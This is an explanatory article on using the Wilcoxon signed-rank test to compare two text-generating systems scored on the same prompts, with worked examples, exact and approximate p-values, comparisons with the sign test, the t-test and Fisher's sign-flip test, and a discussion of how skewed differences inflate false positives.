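# The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing text-generating models on the same examples

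## What is being compared when two systems answer the same prompts?

Frank Wilcoxon published the signed-rank test in 1945 as a way to judge whether the differences between paired measurements lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. Researchers who build text-generating systems now use it to compare two systems on the same prompts.

Suppose a developer runs two news-summarising programs, A and B, on the same 200 articles. Each article yields two summaries, and a scoring method gives each summary a number. Subtracting B's score from A's gives the paired difference, D, for that article. D is positive when A scored higher and negative when B did. The test uses only these 200 values of D, so its result depends heavily on how the summaries were scored.

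### How the score shapes the differences

ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, normally one written by a person. It runs from 0 to 1, so D, the difference between the two systems' scores on the same example, lies between -1 and 1. Most values of D will be small, but a few will be large because a system occasionally produces an empty or off-topic summary. If most of those failures belong to one system, the distribution of D is skewed, with a long tail on one side.

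Skew of this kind is common in search evaluation, a neighbouring field. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, examined 53,703 pairs of search engines that researchers had scored query by query. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero. With 50 queries per pair, about half the pairs had a skewness beyond 0.5 in either direction, and about a quarter went beyond 1. Samples from a symmetric population also come out somewhat skewed by chance, but Urbano found that the search data were well above that level. Summaries differ from search results, but bounded scores and occasional severe failures occur in both.

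Learned metrics replace word matching with a neural network. BERTScore, for example, compares the network's internal representations of the words in the summary and in the reference, so a paraphrase can raise the score. The scores are nearly continuous, so two different summaries rarely get exactly the same score.

A person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) may instead grade each summary from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. The difference D can then take only nine values, from -4 to 4, and for two competent summarisers most differences will be -1, 0 or 1. The data will therefore contain many zeros (articles on which both systems got the same score) and many ties (nonzero differences of the same absolute size).

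Pass/fail scoring is coarser still. For example, the developer might check only whether each summary is free of factual errors. Williams (2026) points out in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* that the difference then has three possible values: 1, 0 and -1. Most of the differences are usually zero. If each summariser passes on 80% of the articles, each fails on 20%, so they can disagree on at most 40%, and at least 60% of the differences are zero.

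A difference can also be zero because the two responses are identical. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) compared base models with updated versions, and some responses were the same before and after the update, so their difference was zero under every judge. A developer who compares two versions of one summariser should expect some zeros for the same reason.

### From 200 articles to all articles

The developer can tell whether A's average is higher on these 200 articles by computing both averages. A test becomes useful when the developer wants to know how the systems compare on articles that neither has seen yet. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For the summarisers, that population is all the news articles on which they might plausibly run. Developers seldom draw their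 test articles at random from such a well-defined population, and results on sports reports are little evidence about performance on court rulings, however small the p-value.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a case that shows why the draw matters. Of 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if both always give the same answers, a different set of 100 questions would move a model's count by about 5 in either direction, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence. The exception is an exam whose questions everyone knows in advance, such as a published driving theory test, where nobody needs to generalise beyond the list. (Chance also enters when a system writes a different summary each time it runs.)

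A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement of no difference that the results may lead researchers to reject. For a test of averages, the null hypothesis is that the mean of D over the whole population of prompts is zero; other tests have different null hypotheses. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers fix a threshold beforehand, usually 0.05, and call the result significant when the p-value falls below it.

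A significance test can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a null hypothesis that is true, and the false positive rate is how often it does so. It can also miss a real difference. Power is how often the test detects a difference of a given size, so a test with 80% power for a gain of 3 ROUGE points misses such a gain one time in five. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) describes the common approach, which is to choose the most powerful test among those whose false positive rate stays at or below the threshold.

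A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, nor the probability that chance alone produced the data. It also does not measure the size or importance of a difference. The American Statistical Association issued both warnings in 2016. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, from students to researchers and teachers of research methods.

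### Why pairing helps

Some articles are hard to summarise for any system. A long investigation with a dozen named people will drag down both scores, and a short agency report will lift both. If the developer ran A on one set of articles and B on another, A might come out ahead merely because its articles were easier. Running both on the same articles removes that explanation, and it also makes the comparison more precise. The variance of the difference, a measure of how widely D spreads from article to article, is

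$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance, Cov(A,B), is positive when the two systems tend to do well on the same articles and badly on the same articles. Whatever difficulty they share then drops out of the difference. Here are invented ROUGE scores, multiplied by 100, for five articles:

| Article | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency report | 52 | 48 | 4 |
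| Match report | 44 | 42 | 2 |
| Court ruling | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| Interview | 28 | 27 | 1 |
| Long investigation | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| **Mean** | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| **Variance** | 160 | 166.5 | 2.5 |

The scores range over more than 30 points, yet D stays between 1 and 5. The covariance is 162, so the variance of D is 160 + 166.5 - 2 × 162 = 2.5, matching the last column. To judge A's lead of 3 points, the developer compares it with its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by the number of articles. With pairing, it is √(2.5/5), or about 0.7. An analysis that ignored the pairing would use √(326.5/5), or about 8.1, and could not distinguish the same lead from chance.

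Real systems agree less closely than these two. In Miller's example, both systems' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so by the formula pairing cuts the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/12. This halves the number of prompts the developer needs to detect a true difference of 0.03 with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, from about 1,450 to about 730. Miller gives 969 because he uses a paired variance of 1/9, which would require a correlation of one third.

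A correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores is a reasonable guess for current models, at least on tests with right and wrong answers. Wang compared all pairs of models on many such tests and found that models of similar overall accuracy tend to get the same questions wrong. The variance of the paired difference was roughly equal to the variance of one model's score, which is half of what an unpaired comparison would give. If difficulty for one system were unrelated to difficulty for the other, the covariance would be zero and pairing would gain nothing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models near 50% accuracy needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing, and about 8 with it. All of Wang's data come from scoring answers for correctness, so the gain from pairing could be larger or smaller for ROUGE or for ratings. The developer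 can compute it from the scores.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"A is better than B" can mean that A has the higher average score, that A wins on more prompts, or that A's text is better. The first two often agree, but they can differ. If A beats B by 1 ROUGE point on 180 of the 200 articles and loses by 20 points on the other 20, A wins on 90% of the articles, but B's average is 1.1 points higher.

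Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, measured how often ranking systems by average score gives a different order from ranking them by a method based on wins. For two systems, the second method amounts to counting the examples on which each scores higher. They used scores from 18 automatic metrics on summarisation, translation, image captioning and dialogue, covering 73,471 pairs of systems. The two rankings put 9% of the pairs in opposite order. Disagreement was worse at the top, with a different best system in 40% of the evaluations. Larger test sets reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

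Peyrard and colleagues recommend counting wins, partly because a few extreme scores can greatly change an average. Some researchers do this, as in *AugAbEx* (2025), a legal summarisation study that compares two sources of summaries by how often each scores higher on the same document. One objection is that a system might lose narrowly on many easy examples but win by a lot on a few hard ones. Peyrard and colleagues reply that if the hard examples matter more, the test set should contain more of them. This is a fair point about badly chosen test sets, but it is less convincing for the two summarisers. A newsroom that publishes every summary may care more about 20 botched ones than about 180 slight improvements, and if botched summaries are rare in practice, a representative test set will contain few of them. The average and the count of wins measure different things, so the developer has to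 decide which one matters before looking at the results.

A statistical test works on the scores, so it addresses at most the first two claims. The claim about the text needs separate evidence that higher scores mean better summaries, because a summary gains ROUGE points by using the same words as the reference, whether or not a reader finds it clearer or more accurate.

### Why researchers turn to Wilcoxon

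For the claim about averages, the standard method is the paired t-test. It divides the mean difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the mean of the paired differences, $s_D$ is their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and n is the number of prompts. For the five articles above, t = 3/(1.58/√5), or about 4.2. The developer then uses Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with n - 1 degrees of freedom to find how often a value at least that far from zero would occur if the true mean were zero. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.013.

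The textbook derivation of that curve assumes that D follows a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit and takes every value in between. ROUGE is limited to values from 0 to 1, ratings come in whole steps, and pass/fail differences have only three possible values, so none of them can be normally distributed. Dror and colleagues report that researchers in natural language processing commonly assume that ROUGE and similar scores are not normal.

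Urbano reviewed 25 statistics books and found that ten contain a table or decision tree for choosing a test. Most of these separate parametric tests, which assume a particular family of distributions such as the normal, from non-parametric tests, which supposedly do not. They direct a researcher with paired data who answers "no" to the question about normality to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Several of the books make a "no" more likely by requiring the scores themselves to be normal, when the derivation of the parametric test concerns only the differences between paired scores.

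Dror and colleagues called the Wilcoxon test applicable to most setups in natural language processing, but they preferred methods that resample the data unless the test set is very large. They counted 17 uses of the t-test and 3 of the Wilcoxon test in the 2017 papers of ACL, the field's main conference. The Wilcoxon test is more popular in research on search engines, where about 65% of papers use the t-test and 25% use Wilcoxon, according to surveys that Urbano cites.

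## How does the Wilcoxon test turn paired scores into a p-value?

Frank Wilcoxon was a physical chemist who worked on insecticides and fungicides at the American Cyanamid Company. He had to run many t-tests on his laboratory measurements, and in 1945 each one meant squaring, summing and taking square roots without an electronic computer. Ranks take far less work because they are small whole numbers that only need to be added. Wilcoxon wanted "a rapid approximate idea of the significance of the differences", as quoted in *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*, an article in Significance. *Wilcoxon, Frank*, a short biography by his former colleague Bradley, also describes his statistical work as a search for fast and easy methods.

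Researchers now choose the test for protection against non-normal data, but Urbano points out that Wilcoxon set out to simplify the arithmetic, not to provide this protection. Wilcoxon conceded in 1949 that his rapid methods did not use all the information in the data.

### Two tests with one name

The 1945 paper *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* opens by distinguishing two kinds of experiment. In one, each treatment has several measurements, and these are not paired across treatments. In the other, the measurements come in pairs, and each pair gives a difference. Wilcoxon proposed a ranking method for each kind, and both now carry his name.

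The rank-sum test is for unpaired measurements. Wilcoxon's example was a trial that tested two fly sprays on eight batches of flies each and measured the percentage killed in each batch. He ranked all 16 percentages together, from lowest to highest, and added up the ranks for each spray. The totals were 91 and 45. If the sprays were equally good, each total would be 68 on average. Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published an equivalent test in 1947, so the rank-sum test is also called the Mann-Whitney test.

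The signed-rank test is for paired scores, such as those of two summaries of the same article. It ranks the differences within the pairs and never compares scores from different articles.

The signed-rank test is easy to confuse with the rank-sum test. *Non-parametric tests*, a chapter of a statistics course, also calls the signed-rank test the "Wilcoxon paired-sample test" and the rank-sum test the "Wilcoxon two-sample test". In the statistical language R, `wilcox.test` runs the rank-sum test on two sets of scores unless the user adds `paired=TRUE`. In SciPy, a Python library, `wilcoxon` runs the signed-rank test and `mannwhitneyu` runs the rank-sum test.

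Using the rank-sum test on paired scores can hide a consistent lead. A scored higher on all five articles in the earlier table. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.06, the smallest value possible with five articles, while the rank-sum test gives p = 0.69 because it ignores the pairing.

### From differences to a rank sum

The signed-rank calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each article to get D.
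2. Ignore the signs and rank the differences by size, giving rank 1 to the smallest.
3. Put the signs back on the ranks.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences. This is the signed-rank sum, W+.

In symbols, with $R_i$ for the rank of the i-th difference,

$$W^+ = \sum_{i:\,D_i>0} R_i.$$

Here are invented ROUGE scores, again multiplied by 100, for eight articles:

| Article | A | B | D | Rank of size | Signed rank |
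|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 37 | +4 | 4 | +4 |
| 2 | 29 | 30 | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| 3 | 52 | 46 | +6 | 6 | +6 |
| 4 | 35 | 32 | +3 | 3 | +3 |
| 5 | 24 | 26 | -2 | 2 | -2 |
| 6 | 47 | 39 | +8 | 8 | +8 |
| 7 | 33 | 28 | +5 | 5 | +5 |
| 8 | 45 | 38 | +7 | 7 | +7 |

The sizes happen to run from 1 to 8, so each one equals its own rank. The positive ranks give W+ = 4 + 6 + 3 + 8 + 5 + 7 = 33, and the negative ranks give W- = 1 + 2 = 3. W+ and W- add up to 36 because the ranks from 1 to n always add up to n(n+1)/2.

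Since the two sums have a fixed total, either one determines the other, and programs differ in which they print. R prints W+ under the name V, while SciPy prints the smaller sum for a two-sided test. R can therefore print 33 and SciPy 3 for the same data.

W+ can also be defined without ranks, as the number of pairs of differences whose average is above zero, including each difference paired with itself. Eight differences make 36 pairs, and in the table only three have an average below zero: -1 with itself, -2 with itself, and -1 with -2. The two definitions agree because the difference with the larger absolute value decides the sign of a pair's average. The +8 on article 6 has a positive average with itself and with the seven differences of smaller absolute value, so it contributes 8 pairs, which is its rank.

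The article is a natural unit here, but scores can be paired on anything both systems share. In *FairLENS*, Wang, Cusick and colleagues (2024) used the signed-rank test to check whether one speech-to-text system treats groups of speakers more evenly than another. For each group, they measured how far a system's error rate lay from its overall error rate, then compared the two systems group by group. The n in this test is the number of groups, not the number of recordings, which was 4,917 in one of their collections. They preferred the signed-rank test to a common alternative that ranks all the systems together, because adding a third system cannot change the signed-rank result for the first two.

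### Where the p-value comes from

A sum of 33 out of a possible 36 looks lopsided. To turn it into a p-value, the developer needs to know how likely each possible sum would be if the null hypothesis were true.

The null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that the differences are symmetric about zero, meaning that +d is exactly as likely as -d for every d. If this holds and the articles are independent of each other, the difference of size 8 on article 6 was equally likely to be +8 or -8, and the same goes for the sign of every other difference. Eight articles therefore have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, all equally likely. In general, n articles have 2ⁿ patterns, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ (Vovk and Wang, 2022, *Nonparametric e-tests of symmetry*).

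Each pattern has its own W+. The p-value is the share of the 256 patterns whose sum is at least as extreme as the one observed. It is easiest to count from the small side, by asking how many patterns give negative ranks that add up to 3 or less. There are five:

| Ranks with a minus sign | W- |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |

The probability of a result at least this favourable to A is therefore 5/256, or about 0.020. This one-sided p-value is right only if the developer decided beforehand to look only for a lead by A. Usually a large lead by B would also have counted as a finding, and the two-sided p-value includes that possibility. Reversing all the signs turns each of the five patterns into one that favours B just as strongly, so the two-sided p-value is 10/256, or about 0.039. If the null hypothesis is true, a result this lopsided in either direction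 occurs in about one in 26 test sets. The difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The result is only just significant. If the loss on article 5 had been 3 points and the win on article 4 had been 2, their ranks would have swapped and W- would have been 4. Two more patterns reach that sum (rank 4 alone, and ranks 1 and 3 together), so the p-value would have been 14/256, or 0.055. With only eight articles, the p-value changes in noticeable steps, so changing two scores by one point each is enough to cross the threshold.

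This calculation uses the order of the differences' sizes, but not the sizes themselves. The statistician Ronald Fisher had already applied the same coin-tossing argument to the actual sizes in 1935. In his sign-flip test, the researcher adds up the differences under every pattern of signs, which was laborious by hand. Fisher's example had 15 pairs and therefore 32,768 patterns, and another experiment with 15 pairs would have needed a new count because its differences had other sizes. Ranks avoid the recount because any 15 differences without zeros or ties have the ranks 1 to 15. The possible sums and their probabilities are then always the same, so one printed table serves every experiment of that size. The table doesn't fit data with zeros or ties, which need corrections.

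### Counting the patterns without listing them

Listing 256 patterns by hand is tedious, and for the developer's 200 articles it is impossible, since 2²⁰⁰ is a number with 61 digits. A recursion, a rule that builds each count from smaller ones, avoids the list. Let $c_n(w)$ be the number of ways to choose some of the ranks 1 to n so that they add up to w. Every such choice either leaves out rank n or includes it. If it leaves out n, the ranks below n must supply the whole of w. If it includes n, they must supply the remaining w - n. So

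$$c_n(w) = c_{n-1}(w) + c_{n-1}(w-n).$$

The starting point is $c_0(0) = 1$, since there is one way to choose nothing and get zero, and every other $c_0(w)$ is zero. Sums below zero also count as zero. The first few rounds look like this:

| n | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
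| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For instance, the 2 in the row for n = 3 is $c_2(3) + c_2(0) = 1 + 1$, because a sum of 3 can come from ranks 1 and 2 or from rank 3 alone. These five columns stop changing from n = 4 onwards, because a rank of 5 or more cannot be part of a sum of 4 or less. The row for n = 8 therefore also begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. Its first four entries add up to 5, the count in the example.

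Vovk and Wang use the same split, between choices with and without the highest rank, to put all the counts into one formula. In its simplest form, $c_n(w)$ is the coefficient of $x^w$ in the product

$$(1+x)(1+x^2)(1+x^3)\cdots(1+x^n).$$

In each bracket, choosing the 1 leaves a rank out, and choosing the power of x puts it in. For n = 3 the product is $1 + x + x^2 + 2x^3 + x^4 + x^5 + x^6$, and its first five coefficients are the counts in the row for n = 3.

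For 200 articles, the recursion takes about 1.4 million additions, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. The exact p-value is therefore easy to compute when the score differences include no zeros or ties, and the approximation in the next paragraphs is now mostly a convenience. Many programs still use it, including R, which switches to it by default when there are 50 or more differences.

### The normal approximation

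W+ is a sum of n independent pieces. Under the null hypothesis, rank i enters the sum with probability one half and otherwise contributes nothing. Its average contribution is i/2 and the variance of that contribution is i²/4. Adding these up over all the ranks gives

$$\text{mean} = \frac{n(n+1)}{4}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{24},$$

which are also the values in Hornik, in *Distribution of the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Statistic*, an R help page. When a sum has many independent pieces and none of them dominates, its distribution is close to the normal bell curve. With eight articles the largest rank still accounts for 31% of the variance. With 200 it accounts for 1.5%.

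For the example, the mean is 8 × 9/4 = 18 and the variance is 8 × 9 × 17/24 = 51. The observed sum of 33 lies

$$z = \frac{33 - 18}{\sqrt{51}} = 2.10$$

standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable lands at least that far from its mean, in either direction, with probability 0.036. The exact answer was 0.039.

Part of the gap arises because W+ takes only whole values while the normal curve is continuous. The usual remedy is a continuity correction, which treats 33 as the interval from 32.5 to 33.5 and measures from the edge nearer the mean. That gives z = 14.5/√51 = 2.03 and p = 0.042, which is slightly too high, whereas the uncorrected p-value was slightly too low. Both approximations are close for such a small sample and lead to the same decision here.

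The formulas also give the threshold for significance on the full test set. With 200 articles and no zeros or ties, the ranks add up to 20,100. Under the null hypothesis, W+ has a mean of 10,050 and a standard deviation of about 820. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis when W+ is above roughly 11,660 or below roughly 8,440. So A needs about 58% of the total rank sum, and does not have to win on nearly every article as it did in the small example.

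### The same scores under other tests

The sign test, another common test for paired scores, uses only the direction of each difference. A won on six of the eight articles, and 37 of the 256 possible sign patterns have six or more wins for A. Doubling for the two-sided test gives p = 74/256, or 0.29, which is far from significant.

The signed-rank test gives 0.039 where the sign test gives 0.29 because it also uses the sizes of the differences. A can win six articles and lose two in 28 ways, depending on where the two losses rank by size. The sign test gives the same p-value for all 28, but the signed-rank test gives a lower one when the losses are smaller. The table shows the only case of the 28 in which both losses are smaller than every win.

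The paired t-test uses the differences themselves. Their mean is 3.75 and their standard deviation is 3.62, so t = 3.75/(3.62/√8) = 2.93, and with 7 degrees of freedom p is about 0.022. This is lower than Wilcoxon's 10/256, or about 0.039, because the t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and eight articles are far too few to check that assumption. Using the sizes instead of the ranks doesn't affect the p-value here, because in this example they are the same numbers. Fisher's sign-flip test also uses the sizes, and it gives 10/256 too.

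Using more of the sizes does not always strengthen the evidence either. Fisher's 15 pairs came from Charles Darwin, who had grown cross-fertilised and self-fertilised maize plants side by side and measured the difference in height. Wilcoxon reused the same data in 1945. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 of the 15 pairs, but the two exceptions were large, with ranks 10 and 14. Vovk and Wang report the sign test and Fisher's test on these data. With the other two tests added, the two-sided p-values are:

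| Test | What it uses | Eight articles | Darwin's 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | signs | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | signs and ranks | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Fisher's sign-flip | signs and sizes | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| Paired t-test | signs, sizes and normality | 0.022 | 0.050 |

The sign test gives the weakest evidence of the four tests for the summaries and by far the strongest for the maize. Tests that take the size of differences into account favour A more than the sign test does, because B's two wins were the smallest differences in the set. They favour cross-fertilisation less, because the two self-fertilised plants that came out ahead did so by a wide margin. A developer who ran all four tests and reported the lowest p-value would pick a different test for each dataset, and would reject true null hypotheses more often than the 0.05 threshold allows.

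The signed-rank test loses little by ignoring part of the data, even in the setting where the t-test is at its best, with large samples, normally distributed differences and a small true lead. Vovk and Wang put its efficiency there at 3/π, or about 0.955, relative to the best possible test, which is equivalent to discarding about one observation in 22. The sign test has an efficiency of 2/π, or about 0.64, equivalent to discarding more than one in three.

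Outside that setting, ranks can be an advantage. Suppose B had produced a nearly empty summary of article 6 and scored 7 instead of 39. The difference would grow from +8 to +40, but it would still be the largest and have rank 8, so the signed-rank test would still give p = 0.039. A's average lead would more than double, from 3.75 to 7.75 points, yet the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.022 to 0.15, because the extreme value increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean. This insensitivity is a drawback if the developer cares about botched summaries, since W+ is the same whether B's worst failure puts it 8 points behind A or 40.

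## What does the test assume, and what if the differences are lopsided?

The p-value for the eight articles is right if the articles are independent of each other and D is symmetric about zero. D does not have to be normal, and its distribution can differ from article to article as long as each one is symmetric about zero. Symmetry is a stricter condition than equal average scores, which two systems can easily have even when D is not symmetric.

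### Where the symmetry comes from

The usual justification for assuming symmetry about zero is exchangeability, which means that swapping the labels A and B on any prompt leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Swapping the labels turns the difference D = A - B into -D, so under exchangeability D and -D have the same distribution, which makes D symmetric about zero. Symmetry does not imply exchangeability, however. If B's score is always A's score plus or minus 1, with equal probability, then D is symmetric even though B's scores are more spread out than A's, and the test cannot detect that kind of difference.

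In a field trial, a researcher can guarantee exchangeability by tossing a coin to decide which plot in each pair gets the fertiliser. If the fertiliser does nothing, the labels "treated" and "untreated" are arbitrary. The labels are also arbitrary when a developer runs one summariser twice with different random seeds and calls the two sets of outputs A and B. Exchangeability is not guaranteed with two different summarisers, because the labels are not assigned to the summaries at random.

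Even identical score distributions are not enough. Suppose the test articles come in equal numbers from three sections of a newspaper, and the ROUGE scores, multiplied by 100, are always these:

| Section | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 30 | 31 | -1 |
| Politics | 31 | 32 | -1 |
| Courts | 32 | 30 | +2 |

Each system scores 30 on a third of the articles, 31 on a third and 32 on a third, so the averages are equal. But A's wins are all by 2 and its losses are all by 1, so D is not symmetric. Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021), in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, show the same thing with simulated search engines. They gave both engines in a pair the same distribution of scores. The skewness of the differences was almost exactly zero under one model of how the two engines' scores vary together, and -2.7 under another.

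### What W+ responds to

Statisticians call the averages of pairs of differences Walsh averages, and W+ counts how many of them are positive. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the differences on two independently drawn articles, the expected value of W+ is

$$E[W^+] = n\,P(D_1 > 0) + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,P(D_1 + D_2 > 0).$$

The first term comes from pairing each difference with itself, and it quickly becomes negligible as the number of articles grows. With 200 articles, only 200 of the 20,100 Walsh averages are of this kind. A's share of the rank sum is therefore close to $P(D_1 + D_2 > 0)$, the probability that A comes out ahead when the developer draws two articles and adds their differences. If the differences are symmetric about zero, this probability is one half (counting a sum of exactly zero as half a win). The test rejects the null hypothesis when the observed share is too far from one half.

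The test therefore concerns the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two independently drawn differences. The median of the Walsh averages estimates it. For the eight articles, the estimate is 4 points, between the mean difference of 3.75 and the median difference of 4.5.

If D is symmetric about any value, its mean (if it exists), median and pseudomedian are equal, so the Wilcoxon test also works as a test of the mean. Without symmetry, the three can favour different systems. In the newspaper example, the mean is 0, the median is -1 and the pseudomedian is +0.5. With 600 articles in those proportions, A has 200 wins of 2 points and 400 losses of 1 point. A win and a loss have a positive average, so all 80,000 pairs of one win and one loss count for A, as do the 20,100 pairs of wins. W+ is therefore 100,100 out of 180,300, and the p-value is 0.014 in A's favour, even though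 B wins on two thirds of the articles and the two systems have the same average score.

It is therefore correct to describe the Wilcoxon test as a test of the median only if the differences are symmetrically distributed, but the description is common. Urbano uses it himself and found the median mentioned in 11 of the 25 textbooks he examined. In research on generated text, *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) states its null hypothesis as a median difference of zero, and *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) uses the median in its one-sided hypotheses.

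### Are the sizes comparable from prompt to prompt?

The test ranks the differences by size, so it assumes that a difference of 2 on one prompt is larger than a difference of 1 on another. This is debatable for ratings. Suppose an LLM judge gives A a 5 and B a 4 on one article, and A a 1 and B a 3 on another. The differences are +1 and -2, so B's win gets the higher rank. But if the labels 1 to 5 only show the order of the summaries, the developer could just as well call the top grade 7. The differences would then be +3 and -2, and A's win would get the higher rank.

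Textbooks are confusing on this point too. Several of the decision trees that Urbano reviewed recommend the Wilcoxon test for ordinal data, which have an order but no meaningful distances, even though the test starts by subtracting one score from another. According to one of his textbooks, the differences can be ordered only if the scores are on an interval scale, where equal steps mean equal amounts. Another requires an "ordered metric" scale, which is somewhat weaker.

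A developer can at least subtract ROUGE scores, but the differences raise a similar problem. A gap of 5 points can come from a word or two in a one-sentence summary, but it takes many more words in a 300-word summary. The signed-rank test gives both gaps the same weight, as does the t-test.

### Equal averages and a significant result

A developer is more likely to meet a pattern where A usually writes slightly better summaries than B but sometimes fails badly. Suppose A is better by 1 point on 80% of articles and worse by 4 points on the other 20%. The mean difference is 0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the two systems are equal on average.

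With 100 articles in exactly those proportions, the 80 wins are the smallest differences and occupy ranks 1 to 80. They are all the same size, so each gets the average of those ranks, 40.5. The 20 losses occupy ranks 81 to 100 and get 90.5 each. This gives

$$W^+ = 80 \times 40.5 = 3240, \qquad W^- = 20 \times 90.5 = 1810.$$

Under the null hypothesis, W+ would have a mean of 2,525 and a standard deviation of about 272, after adjusting for differences of equal size. The observed W+ is 715 above that mean, so z = 715/272 = 2.63 and p is about 0.008, in A's favour. The t-test gives p = 1 because the mean difference is exactly zero.

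The Wilcoxon result would be the same if A's failures were worse, since the 20 losses already have the highest ranks. If A lost those articles by 9 points instead of 4, B would be ahead by a full point on average. The t-test would then give p = 0.015 in favour of B, while the Wilcoxon test would still give p = 0.008 in favour of A, so two developers could publish opposite significant results from the same 100 pairs of summaries.

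Real test sets will not all contain exactly 80 wins. If a developer repeatedly drew 100 articles at random from the population with 1-point wins and 4-point losses, they would find A significantly better about 74% of the time using the Wilcoxon test. Using the t-test, they would find one system or the other significantly better about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

Collecting more articles makes this worse. In the same proportions, 25 articles give p = 0.17, 100 articles give 0.008, and 400 articles give about 0.0000002. This happens because the gap between W+ and its expected value under the null hypothesis grows with the square of n, while the standard deviation of W+ grows only with n to the power 1.5, so z roughly doubles each time n quadruples.

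The t-test doesn't have this problem because it depends on the distribution of the mean difference, which becomes more symmetric as n grows. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent values with finite variance is close to normally distributed, whatever the shape of their own distribution. The skewness of a mean is the skewness of the individual values divided by √n. If D has a skewness of 1, the mean of 50 differences has a skewness of 0.14, and the mean of 500 has a skewness of 0.04.

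### Urbano's case against the test

The 80/20 example is extreme because it has only two possible differences, but its skewness of -1.5 is within the normal range for search engines. About a tenth of Urbano's 53,703 pairs were at least that skewed in one direction or the other, and the most skewed reached about 7. He built the pairs from 1,209 sets of results submitted to TREC, a series of evaluations in which research groups run their search engines on the same queries.

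Urbano then measured how much this affects the rate of false rejections. He generated artificial differences with a true mean of zero and a chosen skewness, drew 100,000 samples at each setting, and ran both tests on every sample at the 0.05 threshold. He took the skewness levels from the TREC data, where only one pair in a hundred has a skewness above 3. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each test rejected the null hypothesis, which should be 5 because the true means are equal.

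| Skewness | t-test, n = 50 | Wilcoxon, n = 50 | t-test, n = 500 | Wilcoxon, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 15.6 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 45.2 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 14.1 | 5.1 | 75.7 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 31.6 | 5.4 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 49.3 | 5.8 | 100 |

With 5,000 queries, a skewness of 0.25 raises the Wilcoxon test's error rate to 32%, and at a skewness of 1 or more the test rejects every time. The t-test's error rate almost doubles in the bottom row at n = 50 and reaches 19% with five queries. But the t-test's error rate falls as the sample grows, while the Wilcoxon test's rises.

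A test set of 200 articles, which is an ordinary size, falls between the two sample sizes. Since z grows with the square root of n, the rates at 50 and 500 imply a rate of about 21% at a skewness of 1, four times the significance level the developer chose.

Urbano also simulated other departures from normality: heavy tails (more extreme values than a normal distribution on both sides), light tails, and coarse scores with few possible values. With 50 queries or more, the false positive rates of both tests stayed between 4.5% and 5.1%. Bounded scores and whole-number ratings are the usual reasons for rejecting the t-test, but they hardly affected it in these simulations. Skewness is one of the easiest signs of non-normality to spot in a plot, so researchers who see it are likely to switch to the Wilcoxon test just when they should avoid it.

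Urbano blames the textbooks. Of the 25 he reviewed, 18 say that non-parametric methods make no assumptions, at least about the shape or parameters of the distribution, and nine call them "distribution-free". Someone who relied on one of these books would have about an even chance of never learning that the Wilcoxon test assumes symmetry. Their treatment of the t-test is also unfair, since only ten discuss how it behaves in large samples and only two identify the assumption that matters in practice, that the sample mean is close to normal. About half of the search papers that Urbano cites on the choice of test mention the symmetry assumption.

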